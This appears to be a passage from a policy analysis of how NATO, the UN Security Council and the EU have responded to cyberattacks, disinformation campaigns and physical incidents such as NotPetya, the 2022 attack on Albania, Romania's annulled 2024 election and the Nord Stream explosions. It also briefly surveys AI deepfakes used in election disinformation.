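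The attackers behind NotPetya hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies that did business in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. Ukraine blamed Russia's security services within days, while the first allies to do so, including the United Kingdom and the United States, waited until 15 February 2018. Russia denied responsibility. NATO's defence ministers were already due to meet two days after the attack, and cyber defence was on the agenda. That puts the response at step four if a general discussion counts, and at step three if it does not.

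NotPetya is the most expensive case in the table, but Article 5 was difficult to apply to it. Its main target was Ukraine, which is not a NATO member, and the losses in allied countries fell mostly on private companies, whose insurers and shareholders could cover them. It is also unclear whether the attackers meant to hit allied countries.

The AcidRain malware disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Both Ukraine's forces and customers in allied countries used the network. The allies that invoked Article 4 that day did so because of the invasion. Four days later, a NATO official repeated that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 and that several smaller ones together might too, according to The Express Tribune's *Cyberattack on NATO could trigger collective defence clause* (2022).

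Allies disagreed over how to respond to this attack. In The Record's *US cyber ambassador* (2023), Nathaniel Fick, then the top US diplomat for cybersecurity, recalled that several countries on the eastern flank wanted something "more assertive", while the United States was "not in a hurry to invoke Article 5". On 10 May, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia for the attack.

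Across the five cases, greater damage did not bring a stronger response. Estonia's losses were small compared with those from NotPetya, yet its case clearly reached a ministers' meeting. Estonia was also the only NATO member among the victims to accuse a foreign government within two weeks of the attack, and it had the weakest public evidence.

### Albania, 2022

No other ally is known to have come as close as Albania to invoking Article 5 over a cyberattack. Albania joined NATO in 2009, and by 2022 it provided about 95 percent of government services online.

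The hackers had been inside the Albanian government's network for about 14 months before the attack, according to an FBI investigation summarised in CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*. They got in through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software and copied emails for about a year. On 15 July 2022, they released ransomware, followed by a *wiper*, malware that destroys data. The government took down its websites and online services, and on 12 August announced that its main public portal was fully working again.

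A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility and published what it said were government documents. Its motive was fairly clearly that Albania shelters about 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group. An event linked to the MEK was planned near the city of Durrës for 23 and 24 July, and the attackers complained in their ransom note of taxes going to "DURRES terrorists".

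Official accounts of the damage differ. Prime Minister Edi Rama said that no data had been irreversibly wiped and that every system was working again. The White House said in its *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022) that the attack "destroyed government data". Both could be true if Albania restored the lost data from backups. Rama had a political reason to play down the damage, since his government had moved public services online.

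On 7 September, Rama blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, giving embassy staff 24 hours to leave. He called the attack "State-sponsored aggression" and his response extreme but proportionate. No country had cut off relations over a cyberattack before, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace. Iran denied involvement and accused Albania of hosting a "terrorist cult".

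The allies responded publicly over three days. The United States blamed Iran on 7 September, and the North Atlantic Council and the EU issued statements of solidarity the next day. On 9 September, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. The same day, hackers attacked again, hitting the police system that records people entering and leaving Albania. The authorities suspended it, and queues formed at the border. Albania blamed the "same aggressors" within two days.

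Rama later said that his government had considered invoking Article 5. "It was too much for us to think about," he told Politico, as quoted in The Hill, whose reporters attributed the decision not to invoke it to a wish to avoid needless escalation. The evidence for how seriously the government considered it is thin because it comes only from Rama, after the event. He also described the damage as minimal, which would have made it hard to argue that the cyberattack amounted to an armed attack.

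In the Council's statement, the allies "acknowledge" that Albania and others had attributed the attack to Iran, but they did not collectively accuse Iran. NATO had used the same wording in 2021, when Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed China for attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. This wording lets all the allies support a statement without each having to judge the evidence, and it fits their agreed position that each government decides for itself whom to blame.

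On 21 September, senior NATO officials visited Tirana to assess the attack and discuss further support. NATO reported at the time that its own and allied experts were helping Albania, but did not say how many experts were involved or what help they were giving. NATO also has rapid reaction teams of cyber specialists that should be ready to travel within 24 hours if the Council approves a request. According to *NATO's Approach to Cybersecurity*, a study by Codreanu from the Romanian Diplomatic Institute, Albania did not ask for a team and NATO did not send one.

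Most of the publicly known practical help came from the United States and Microsoft. American officials and companies had been working in Albania for weeks before the accusation. A US military team later spent three months searching Albanian networks for intruders, its first such operation there, and had returned home by March 2023. Fick called the American help significant, both financially and technically.

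Codreanu calls NATO's own response vague and notes that leaders did not mention Albania in their summit communiqué the following year. Asked in an interview about support for Albania's cyber defence, Rama said, "They are not being fully supportive in that, as much as we would wish" (Martin, 2023).

Breaking off relations was severe, but it ranks below a joint statement on the response ladder because only one government did it. The Council's statement and the American sanctions put the case at step three. It would have reached step four if ambassadors discussed it at one of their weekly meetings. They probably did, but there is no public account of it.

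Albania could also have asked for consultations under Article 4. The July attack was already 54 days old when Albania accused Iran in September. The attack on the border system gave it a new opportunity, because a culprit was named within two days and the allies were already paying attention. Still, no emergency meeting followed.

### How small attacks might add up

Albania also makes a good test of cumulative effects, because it suffered a run of incidents with an apparent common source.

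| Date | Incident | Who the evidence points to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 to June 2022 | Hackers copy government emails | Iranian state hackers, according to the FBI | Loss of confidential information |
| July 2022 | Ransomware and wiper attack | Iran, according to Albania and allies | Public services offline, some for up to four weeks |
| From July 2022 | Leaks of government and police data | Iran, according to the US, for the leaks after the July attack | Exposure of officials and of people under investigation |
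| September 2022 | Attack on the border system | Iran, according to Albania | Queues at the border |
| A later year | 48 attacks counted by Rama | Not stated | No significant damage |

None of these incidents is an armed attack by itself. Some legal scholars accept that a series of smaller related incidents can amount to one if its purpose is to destabilise a state or win political concessions from it. A lawyer arguing for Albania would first show that one state was behind the incidents and that they had a common purpose, such as forcing Albania to expel the MEK. The lawyer would then combine the effects and ask whether one conventional operation that closed public services for weeks, disrupted the border and exposed police files would count as an armed attack.

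The argument is weakest in the following places.

- **Authors.** Rama spoke of four hacker groups working for Iran. Adding up their attacks requires evidence that Iran directed them or was substantially involved in their actions. The 48 later attacks, which Rama mentioned in remarks reported by the Bulgarian news site Fakti, could include the work of criminals or of another state. NATO's press office spoke of incidents by the same attacker, so Albania could not simply add a Russian attack to an Iranian one.

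- **Targets.** The hackers also sent false messages to customers of several banks, and the MEK may have been a target as much as the government was. Copying emails is espionage, which international law does not generally treat as force. It is doubtful whether any amount of it can contribute to an armed attack. If the email theft and the leaks do not count, the case depends on two disruptive attacks.

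- **Time.** Eight weeks separated the July and September attacks. NATO has not said whether incidents must fall within a set period or whether the count runs on indefinitely. Self-defence must also be necessary to stop or repel an attack. Force used long after Albania had restored its systems would look like punishment, which the law on the use of force does not allow.

Even if every link is accepted, the incidents add up to about a month of disrupted services, some border delays and a damaging leak, with no reported deaths. That probably falls short of an armed attack. Adding up the effects of several incidents would help a victim's case more if each incident were already serious.

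In *The "Aggregated" Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Brigadier General Paul Ducheine of the NATO Defence College extends the idea to several attackers and several victims at once. He imagines that in December 2031 malware disables a payment system across Europe, ransomware stops trains and causes a fatal collision, and sabotage cuts off power in Sweden and Denmark. The clues point to Belarus, Russia and a Chechen hacking group. In his scenario, the Council considers the effects, victims and attackers together and invokes Article 5.

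Ducheine argues that such a decision would be defensible if the attackers shared a goal or acted under some common command. He concedes that proving those connections may be hard and often takes a long time. The scenario includes deaths and physical sabotage, which makes it a much stronger case than Albania's, but he still presents the decision as the first of its kind.

### Does the vague threshold deter attackers?

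People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that no cyberattack has triggered Article 5. Some think the threshold has deterred attackers from crossing it. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company Mandiant, argued in 2023 that Russia seemed to understand roughly what would trigger Article 5. He pointed out that Russia had not used its most advanced techniques in Ukraine, and thought it might have been unsure whether the damage would spread further.

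This is weak evidence that NATO's policy deters attacks. Ukraine is not a member, so Article 5 could have restrained Russia there only through fear that attacks would spill over into member states. Russia may also have lacked the time to prepare better attacks, or found missiles more useful. There would be no record of a blackout in an allied capital whether Article 5 had deterred one or no government had ever intended one.

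The other conclusion is that vagueness gives attackers a lot of room to operate safely. Fick argued that adversaries do things to allies digitally that they would never attempt physically, because NATO's policy on physical attacks is clear. He placed the attack on Albania in a "middle" between nuisances and attacks that kill people or cripple infrastructure, and wondered whether it called for tougher deterrence.

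Events in Albania support him. Hackers attacked the border system one day after the Council condemned the July attack and said allies would consider collective responses. Two years later, Albania's Permanent Mission to the UN told the Security Council that sophisticated attacks were continuing. Russia's activity has also continued. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council concerning Russian malicious cyber* (2025) lists accusations that six allies made against Russian military intelligence over two years.

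A clear threshold would not necessarily work better. If NATO announced that only deaths or lasting physical damage would count, it would reassure anyone planning an attack like the one on Albania. A lower threshold would require allies to respond to such attacks with measures that Albania itself decided were too much.

The two conclusions also concern different kinds of attack. Fear of Article 5 may well help prevent an attack that would kill hundreds of people, though the public record cannot prove it. The evidence that the policy fails to prevent smaller attacks is much stronger. Nathalie Jaarsma, the Dutch ambassador for cyber policy, said in 2023 that cyberattacks generally fall below the threshold, that some countries wanted to count them together, and that allies still needed to discuss where their thresholds were.

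## Have disinformation campaigns led to emergency meetings?

No government appears to have obtained an emergency meeting of the Security Council, NATO or the EU over a disinformation campaign against it. Russia obtained an emergency Security Council meeting in March 2022, and then two more, over a claim about Ukrainian laboratories that several other members called disinformation.

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. It makes a weaker case for an emergency meeting than a cyberattack does, because harm to what people believe and whom they trust is harder to measure than locked computers and cancelled operations. Many campaigns also run for months or years, so there is no obvious day to call ambassadors together.

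No treaty sets a threshold for disinformation. Under the scale-and-effects test, an armed attack must have results like those of a conventional attack, which false news stories hardly ever have. International law forbids states to coerce one another in their domestic affairs, but governments disagree about whether misleading voters is coercion. According to the Council of the EU's *Council adopts conclusions on advancing the EU’s capacity to counter hybrid threats*, perpetrators design hybrid threats to stay below the level of an act of war.

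NATO has said since 2016 that hybrid attacks could lead it to invoke Article 5. Eitvydas Bajarūnas, a Lithuanian ambassador writing for CEPA, a Washington research institute, wants the alliance to be clearer about which attacks would qualify. His examples include manipulating elections to undermine a member's sovereignty. Article 4 would be much easier to use, since it requires no attack.

### Three campaigns

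| Campaign | Start of the count | Time to attribution | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| US election, 2016 | 22 July 2016, when WikiLeaks published Democratic Party emails | 77 days | 3: sanctions |
| Doppelganger | February 2022, the earliest known activity | About 16 months | 3: sanctions |
| Romanian election, 2024 | 24 November 2024, the first round of voting | 10 days for partial attribution, 296 for the prosecutors' evidence | 4: raised at a scheduled summit |

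Before the 2016 US election, Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published many of them. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, also ran social media accounts that posed as American. On 7 October 2016, US intelligence and homeland security officials said they were confident that the Russian government had directed the email thefts. President Barack Obama had already warned Vladimir Putin in private at a summit in China. After the election, Obama imposed sanctions on two Russian intelligence services and expelled 35 Russian officials. Most of the public evidence came later, in an intelligence assessment in January 2017 and in indictments in 2018 that named individual officers. Russia denied interfering.

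The United States does not appear to have asked for a Security Council meeting, though it could have. Obama's officials worried that a more forceful accusation before the 2016 vote would look like an attempt to help Clinton. From January 2017 the decision belonged to Donald Trump, who had won the election and repeatedly questioned the intelligence findings. Election interference can therefore help choose the government that decides whether to complain about it.

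The part of the operation that researchers have measured probably had little effect on voters. A 2023 study in *Nature Communications* by Gregory Eady and colleagues tracked nearly 1,500 Americans' Twitter feeds and survey answers during the campaign. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Internet Research Agency's posts, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study did not cover Facebook or the leaked emails, which received far more press coverage.

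The Doppelganger campaign copied the websites of real news organisations and filled the copies with pro-Russian articles. *Inside Doppelganger* (2024), an investigation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, names *Le Monde*, *The Washington Post* and *Der Spiegel* among the outlets copied, and says the operators also forged the website of Germany's interior ministry. Fake accounts on Facebook and X automatically spread links to the articles. The articles often portrayed Ukraine negatively, though some were distorted rather than wholly false.

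EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed the Doppelganger operation in September 2022. Its *Doppelganger hub* dates the start of the activity to February 2022 at the latest and names two Russian companies, Struktura and Social Design Agency, as the alleged operators. France publicly blamed Russian actors, including state bodies, on 13 June 2023, according to EUvsDisinfo's *One of These Things is Not Like The Others* (2023). France relied on a report by VIGINUM, its agency that investigates foreign disinformation. On 28 July, the EU sanctioned seven people and five organisations, according to Agence Europe's *EU sanctions seven people and five Russian entities*. One of the organisations had close ties to Russian military intelligence.

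The campaign continued after the sanctions and targeted the 2024 European Parliament elections, according to European-Security's *Doppelgänger Strikes Back*. It may have persuaded few people, since EU DisinfoLab said public data raised doubts about its success. The group was more troubled that the campaign had run for months on servers inside the EU, apparently without consequences for the operators.

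Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom few voters had heard of a few weeks earlier, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 4 December, Romania's defence council declassified intelligence documents on the campaign. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, the intelligence service believed that Georgescu had received massive promotion on TikTok with Russian backing, through coordinated accounts and paid posts. *It's official*, a more precise report by the Romanian fact-checking site Veridica, says that the documents blamed Russia for cyberattacks during the election but attributed the TikTok campaign only to an unnamed state whose methods resembled Russia's. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the election, less than two days before the second round.

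This early evidence was thin. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an article critical of the annulment, points out that the documents did not mention foreign funding. The few concrete findings included $381,000 in payments to influencers and 100 influencer accounts paid to use three hashtags, none of which named Georgescu. Rachieru's *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (2026) says the presidency later conceded that the court's evidence had been incomplete but insisted that subsequent checks had confirmed it.

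Stronger evidence came on 16 September 2025, when Prosecutor General Alex Florența said that investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia that had targeted Romanians during the campaign (Romania Insider, *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). President Nicușor Dan, elected in the rerun, said that until then the authorities had had no proof that Russia had interfered through advertising.

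Even so, on 27 November 2026, almost two years after the annulment, Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said that the court had not annulled the election because of Russian influence. He cited opaque funding and promotion and the abuse of social media (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Within hours he clarified that the ruling had not rested directly on Russian interference, but that this did not mean there had been no attempts at it (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*). A government asking its allies to meet in December 2024 would have had a hard time explaining exactly what Russia had done.

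NATO foreign ministers held a scheduled meeting in Brussels on 3 and 4 December 2024. On the first day, Secretary General Mark Rutte said he could not comment on elections in allied countries, according to SpotMedia's *What Mark Rutte says about the risk*. The next morning, answering a question about Georgia and Moldova, he condemned any interference in free elections in NATO countries, according to NATO's transcript. Romania released its documents that evening. Six days later, the president of Moldova, which is not a NATO member, spoke to the North Atlantic Council, and Rutte praised her country's resilience to Russian interference. There is no public sign that Romania asked for a meeting about its own election.

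Romania did not get formal statements from its allies until July 2025. The EU noted that Romania had blamed Russia for a hybrid attack on its election, and the North Atlantic Council named Romania among the targets of Russian military hackers. Dan called these the first official NATO and EU condemnations of attempts to interfere in the election, according to Radio Romania International's *Europe and Russia’s hybrid war* (2025). In October he gave European leaders a document on the interference at a scheduled summit in Copenhagen, which puts the case at step four.

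No published study has established how many votes the campaign moved. The Romanian presidency argues that the effect on voters was obvious, because Georgescu was polling at 3 percent two weeks before the vote and won 23 percent. The jump shows that something changed quickly or that the polls were wrong, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of paid promotion from Georgescu's own appeal.

### The laboratories claim, March 2022

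On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, its defence ministry said it had found evidence of US-funded military biological programmes there. The United States called this "total nonsense". Ukraine did have biological research facilities, but the US State Department said they were diagnostic and biodefence laboratories. The Security Council met at Russia's request on 11 March, five days after the first allegation. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine Briefing* (2022), it was the first meeting on the war that Russia had called. Albania, the United States and other members had requested the three earlier ones.

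The meeting was public and lasted nearly two hours. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine were running dangerous experiments on diseases such as plague and anthrax. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, replied that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, according to the UN summary. Albania, France, the United Kingdom and the United States accused Russia of lying. China said any concern about biological weapons deserved the Council's attention.

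Russia obtained a second meeting on 18 March, which several members called a "charade", and a third on 13 May. The UN's answer did not change. At the third meeting, Russia's representative said that "only our special military operation is able to prevent that dangerous activity", according to the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022). Russia thus put its case for the war on the official record three times without persuading the Council. It asked for an investigation that autumn, but the Council rejected its draft on 2 November, with only China joining Russia in favour.

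The harm Russia alleged was unproven, and most members who spoke against it thought it was invented. The meetings happened because a Council member wanted them and kept asking, which can matter more than proof of harm. Georgia, Albania and Romania had far better evidence that something had happened to them, but none is known to have requested an emergency meeting.

Insisting on a meeting does not always secure one. Russia was just as insistent in May 2019 over Ukraine's language law, but lost the vote on whether to meet. In 2022 it had two advantages. The Council was already meeting every few days about the war in Ukraine, and the allegation concerned weapons of mass destruction, which members find hard to refuse to discuss. Members who thought the claim false may also have preferred to rebut it in public. A government complaining of fake news sites would have neither advantage.

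### Disinformation made with AI

AI has made it cheap to copy a voice or face. So far, governments and regulators have responded to these copies much as they do to other fakes.

- **Ukraine, March 2022.** Hackers put a fabricated video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his troops to surrender. He denounced it the same day. This happened between Russia's first two meetings on the laboratories, and nobody called a meeting about the video.
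- **Slovakia, September 2023.** Days before a parliamentary election, an audio clip circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Fact-checkers judged it a fake. His party came second, but the winning party had already been strong in the polls, so the result says little about the clip's effect.
- **New Hampshire, January 2024.** Automated calls in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The culprit was an American political consultant. The federal communications regulator fined him $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges.
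- **US diplomacy, June 2025.** An impostor using an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice contacted at least three foreign ministers. The State Department warned its diplomats.
- **Ireland, October 2025.** A fake news bulletin showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing days before the vote. The electoral commission took it up with Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Connolly won easily.

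None of these cases is known to have led to even a joint statement by several governments. Victims could often expose the fake within hours, which removed the urgency, and in New Hampshire there was no foreign state to accuse. No one has reliably measured how many votes any of the three election fakes changed.

In Romania, AI was part of a larger campaign. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* reports that the Constitutional Court cited AI along with other opaque digital technology. Florența described a flood of AI-made messages meant to stir up tension. The annulment of the election was an extraordinary response, but it came from a national court whose main concerns were hidden promotion and undeclared spending.

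The Security Council has discussed disinformation only in general terms. In December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an Arria-formula meeting on how AI affects hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both countries' Council terms ended that month, which probably influenced the timing more than any particular fake did.

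### Standing machinery

The EU now has officials and procedures for handling disinformation without calling ministers together. Its *hybrid toolbox*, set up in 2022, combines measures ranging from sanctions to support for a member under attack. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, lets the European Commission demand data from companies such as TikTok and open proceedings against them.

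These procedures started quickly in Romania. The Commission sent TikTok a formal request for information on 29 November 2024, five days after the first round of the election, and on 5 December ordered it to preserve data, according to the DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. Companies and other signatories of the EU's disinformation code activated a rapid response system for the election. Officials from the Commission, the EU's diplomatic service, its police agency and its cybersecurity agency shared evidence in an informal crisis task force, according to the European Commission (2024).

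On 6 December, the day of the annulment, the national regulators who enforce the Digital Services Act held an unscheduled meeting on the election, although their next regular one was only six days away, according to the European Commission's *Ad hoc Meeting of the European Board for Digital Services* (2024). It does not count as an emergency meeting, because no ambassadors, ministers or leaders took part.

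NATO relies more on regular meetings, joint statements and exchanges between specialists than on emergency meetings. NATO's *Algorithmic invasions* (2025), an article in the alliance's magazine, used Romania as a case study and called for information security to become part of NATO's strategy. In October 2026, Bucharest hosted the alliance's annual symposium on hybrid threats, according to NATO (2026).

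These arrangements probably make urgent meetings less likely, because a government can get help and show its voters that it is acting without asking ministers to travel. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because few of them existed in 2016, and the United States did not ask for a meeting then either. NATO also has standing air patrols, yet Poland and Estonia still invoked Article 4 over airspace violations in 2025.

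The EU is considering an emergency consultation mechanism that could cover an attack on an election. But Romania could already have asked for an extraordinary session of EU foreign ministers in December 2024, and it does not appear to have done so.

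## What kinds of event do bring emergency meetings?

Emergency meetings have mostly followed physical acts, such as shelling, explosions, airspace violations and, in one case, a nerve agent attack. Several of these acts killed nobody and did little damage. Governments met over one without knowing who was responsible, and over another while many of them suspected the wrong country. These cases are useful for comparison because an emergency meeting can't require any feature that one of them lacked.

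### NATO's nine Article 4 consultations

NATO's published list of Article 4 consultations ends in September 2025. The total was probably still nine in late November 2026, because a report that month on the Russian state news site Vesti, *В НАТО призвали страны реже запрашивать консультации по статье 4* (Ананьева, 2026), still gave the Polish and Estonian requests of 2025 as the latest. The results in the table come from NATO's list and the Belfer Center.

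| Date | Requested by | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2003 | Türkiye | Threat of attack as war approached in Iraq | Defensive deployment until early May |
| 22 June 2012 | Türkiye | Syria shot down a Turkish jet | Condemnation |
| 3 October 2012 | Türkiye | Syrian shells killed five civilians | Patriot air defence missiles, after a further request |
| 3 March 2014 | Poland | Russia's actions in Ukraine | Allied forces sent to the Black Sea |
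| 26 July 2015 | Türkiye | Terrorist attacks | Condemnation |
| 28 February 2020 | Türkiye | Air strikes killed Turkish soldiers in Syria | Condemnation, more air defence |
| 24 February 2022 | Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Stronger defences in the east |
| 10 September 2025 | Poland | Russian drones in Polish airspace | New air defence operation, Eastern Sentry |
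| 23 September 2025 | Estonia | Russian fighter jets in Estonian airspace | Covered by Eastern Sentry |

None of these requests was about a cyberattack. Six followed an attack on the requesting country's people or aircraft, or an intrusion into its airspace. The other three, in 2003, 2014 and 2022, came from countries that had not been attacked but had a neighbour at war or about to be. They feared physical force and wanted protection in advance.

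Consultations do not always bring quick agreement. In 2003, Belgium, France and Germany blocked planning for Türkiye's defence because they thought it would imply that war in Iraq was inevitable. Türkiye then requested consultations, and six days later the allies ended the deadlock by moving the decision to a committee that did not include France.

Governments have also settled for less than they first wanted. According to the Belfer Center, Türkiye originally sought Article 5 in October 2012, after the shells killed its citizens, then asked for consultations instead. In November 2026, Poland similarly settled for an extraordinary meeting instead of Article 4.

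### Seven incidents short of war

The table shows the number of days from the start of each incident to the first emergency meeting in each forum. For Przewodów, a Polish village where a missile landed in 2022, the first meeting was among leaders already at a summit in Bali.

| Incident | Days to emergency meeting | Deaths | Physical damage | Culprit known when governments met? | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
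| Skripal poisoning, 4 March 2018 | 10 (Security Council) | None by then, one in July | Contaminated sites in Salisbury | UK blamed Russia, which denied it | UK |
| Nord Stream explosions, 26 September 2022 | 4 (Security Council) | None | Three of four pipelines ruptured | No | Russia |
| Missile at Przewodów, 15 November 2022 | 1 (leaders in Bali, then NATO) | 2 | Grain facility hit | No, and many suspected Russia wrongly | US president, for the Bali meeting |
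| Exploding devices in Lebanon, 17 September 2024 | 3 (Security Council) | At least 37 | Thousands of pagers and radios, about 3,000 people injured | Israel suspected but silent | Lebanon, with Algeria |
| Drones over Poland, 10 September 2025 | 0 (NATO), 2 (Security Council) | None | One house badly damaged | Yes, though governments disputed the intent | Poland |
| Jets over Estonia, 19 September 2025 | 3 (Security Council), 4 (NATO) | None | None | Yes, though Russia denied the violation | Estonia |
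| Missiles in Poland, 20 November 2026 | 3 (NATO) | None | None reported | Yes, though Russia denied it | Poland |

In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. At first it seemed they might have taken drugs, but British government scientists then identified a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. On 12 March, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. The Security Council met two days later but adopted no text. Russia called another meeting in April to dispute the accusation. Both Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent.

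The Nord Stream gas pipelines run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. The explosions happened in waters where Denmark and Sweden have economic rights but not full sovereignty. Seismologists recorded the blasts, and gas bubbled up at the surface for days. Russia, whose state-controlled company Gazprom owned most of the pipelines, asked for the Council meeting. On the day the Council met, Vladimir Putin blamed "Anglo-Saxons" without offering proof. Russia proposed an international investigation the following March, but only Brazil and China voted with it, and the other twelve members abstained. German prosecutors later pursued Ukrainian suspects, while Ukraine's government denied involvement.

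Neither Denmark nor Germany, the NATO members most directly concerned, invoked Article 4. The allies instead issued a joint statement that called the explosions sabotage but named no culprit. The explosions therefore reached step five of the response ladder at the UN, where Russia wanted a meeting, but step three at NATO.

Israel did not publicly acknowledge the operation in Lebanon until November, about two months after the Council met.

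About twenty drones crossed into Poland, and allied aircraft shot down several of them. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus said the drones had strayed because of electronic jamming. Nine days later, three Russian fighters flew through Estonian airspace over the Gulf of Finland for about twelve minutes. Poland and Estonia both took these incidents to NATO and the UN Security Council. Estonia's foreign minister said this was the country's first request for an emergency Council meeting in 34 years as a UN member, a period that includes the 2007 cyberattacks against it.

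The missiles that landed in Poland in November 2026 caused no damage or casualties, according to Euronews' *НАТО обсудит в Брюсселе падение трех российских ракет в Польше* (2026). They came down about 35 kilometres from European troops rehearsing a possible postwar mission to Ukraine. Polish prosecutors traced them to a factory in Dubna, near Moscow, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the incident a probable provocation. Donald Trump called it a "mistake", according to a Washington Post headline listed in Semblen's *Three Russian missiles hit Poland; no-fly zone planned*.

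The allies met anyway but did not settle what to do. NATO sent a surveillance plane. Poland had asked its allies to consider shooting down approaching missiles while they were still over Ukraine, but on 1 December Secretary General Mark Rutte said there was "no consensus" on the idea.

### Explanations that the cases rule out

The Council met four days after the Nord Stream pipelines were blown up, before anyone had publicly established who did it. Russia had already chosen whom to blame, which means that a government needs a suspicion and a reason to air it. Most victims of cyberattacks have both, so the common explanation that they cannot quickly prove who attacked them does not adequately account for the lack of emergency meetings.

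NATO has also met without a confirmed culprit. Its first decision on Article 5, in September 2001, depended on a finding that the attack "was directed from abroad" (NATO, 2001). Allies could set the same condition after a cyberattack.

Financial cost does not explain the difference either. The jets over Estonia brought an emergency meeting although they damaged nothing, while NotPetya was costly and brought none. Deaths are not necessary, since in five of the seven incidents nobody had died by the time governments met.

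Governments met over the drones in Poland while they still disagreed about whether Russia had sent them there on purpose. Doubt about intent therefore doesn't always prevent an emergency meeting, though it might make some governments hesitate over a cyberattack that could have spread by accident, as NotPetya may have done.

An event can bring an emergency meeting even after it is over. The Russian jets had left Estonia three days before the Security Council met, but Estonia wanted to put Russia's conduct on the record and discourage the next violation. A government hit by malware could want the same, even if the attack ended before ambassadors could gather, as WannaCry largely did.

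These cases show that a government can get an emergency meeting without attribution, high costs or deaths, so the absence of these factors cannot by itself explain why cyber incidents rarely lead to one. A confident accusation or casualties probably still make a meeting easier to get.

### What the meetings had in common

Most events that led to emergency meetings shared four features. Something physical happened to a country's territory, property or people, and the public could see it at once or within days. A government wanted a meeting and had a familiar procedure for getting one.

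All seven incidents involved a physical act, as did most of the events behind the Article 4 requests. The other requests followed events involving a war in a neighboring country. Nord Stream shows that the act need not violate a state's territory, since the pipelines lay outside territorial waters. The Lebanon case suggests that the physical result matters more than the method, because the Lebanese government itself called the explosions a cyberattack.

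In at least one clear exception, Russia obtained three Security Council meetings on the Ukrainian laboratories although nothing had exploded and nobody had fallen ill.

A physical act does not always bring an emergency meeting either. YAC News, a little-known outlet, reported in *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026) that an armed Russian cruise missile exploded in Poland about four months before the November 2026 incident. Poland did not invoke Article 4 then. The airspace violations that the North Atlantic Council discussed in August 2026 also brought no emergency meeting.

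The best test of the **visibility** condition is a pair of attacks that investigators linked to the same two men. In October 2014, an explosion at an ammunition depot in the Czech village of Vrbětice killed two workers and looked like an accident. In April 2021, the Czech government blamed Russian military intelligence for it, and police sought two men whom Britain had already charged over the other attack, the Skripal poisoning. Russia denied involvement in both.

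The Vrbětice explosion was deadlier than the Salisbury attack had been when the Security Council met, and it did far more damage. The Czech government expelled Russian diplomats, and the North Atlantic Council issued a statement of solidarity. Czechia did not invoke Article 4, and there is no public sign that it asked for a Security Council meeting. Its response came more than six years after the explosion, whereas the Council met ten days after the Salisbury attack. The comparison is imperfect because Britain has a permanent seat on the Council and Czechia had no seat at the time.

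Stuxnet fits the same pattern. It damaged Iranian nuclear equipment slowly and inside a closed site, so Iran's engineers could mistake the damage for ordinary breakdowns. The exploding pagers in Lebanon also depended on secret technical work, but the harm was obvious within minutes.

Visibility alone is not enough, however. WannaCry and NotPetya were obvious on the first day, and newspapers around the world reported them.

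**A government has to want the meeting.** This condition is nearly a truism, but it separates cases in which governments tried and failed to get a meeting from cases in which none tried. On 20 November 2026, the French foreign minister went further than Poland and called for a Security Council meeting the same day, after Russian strikes on Ukraine killed eight people and damaged France's embassy in Kyiv, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France calls for UN Security Council meeting after Russian strikes kill eight*. More than thirty UN members condemned both the strikes and the violation of Polish airspace, according to Ukrinform's *Понад три десятки країн ООН засудили удари по Україні*.

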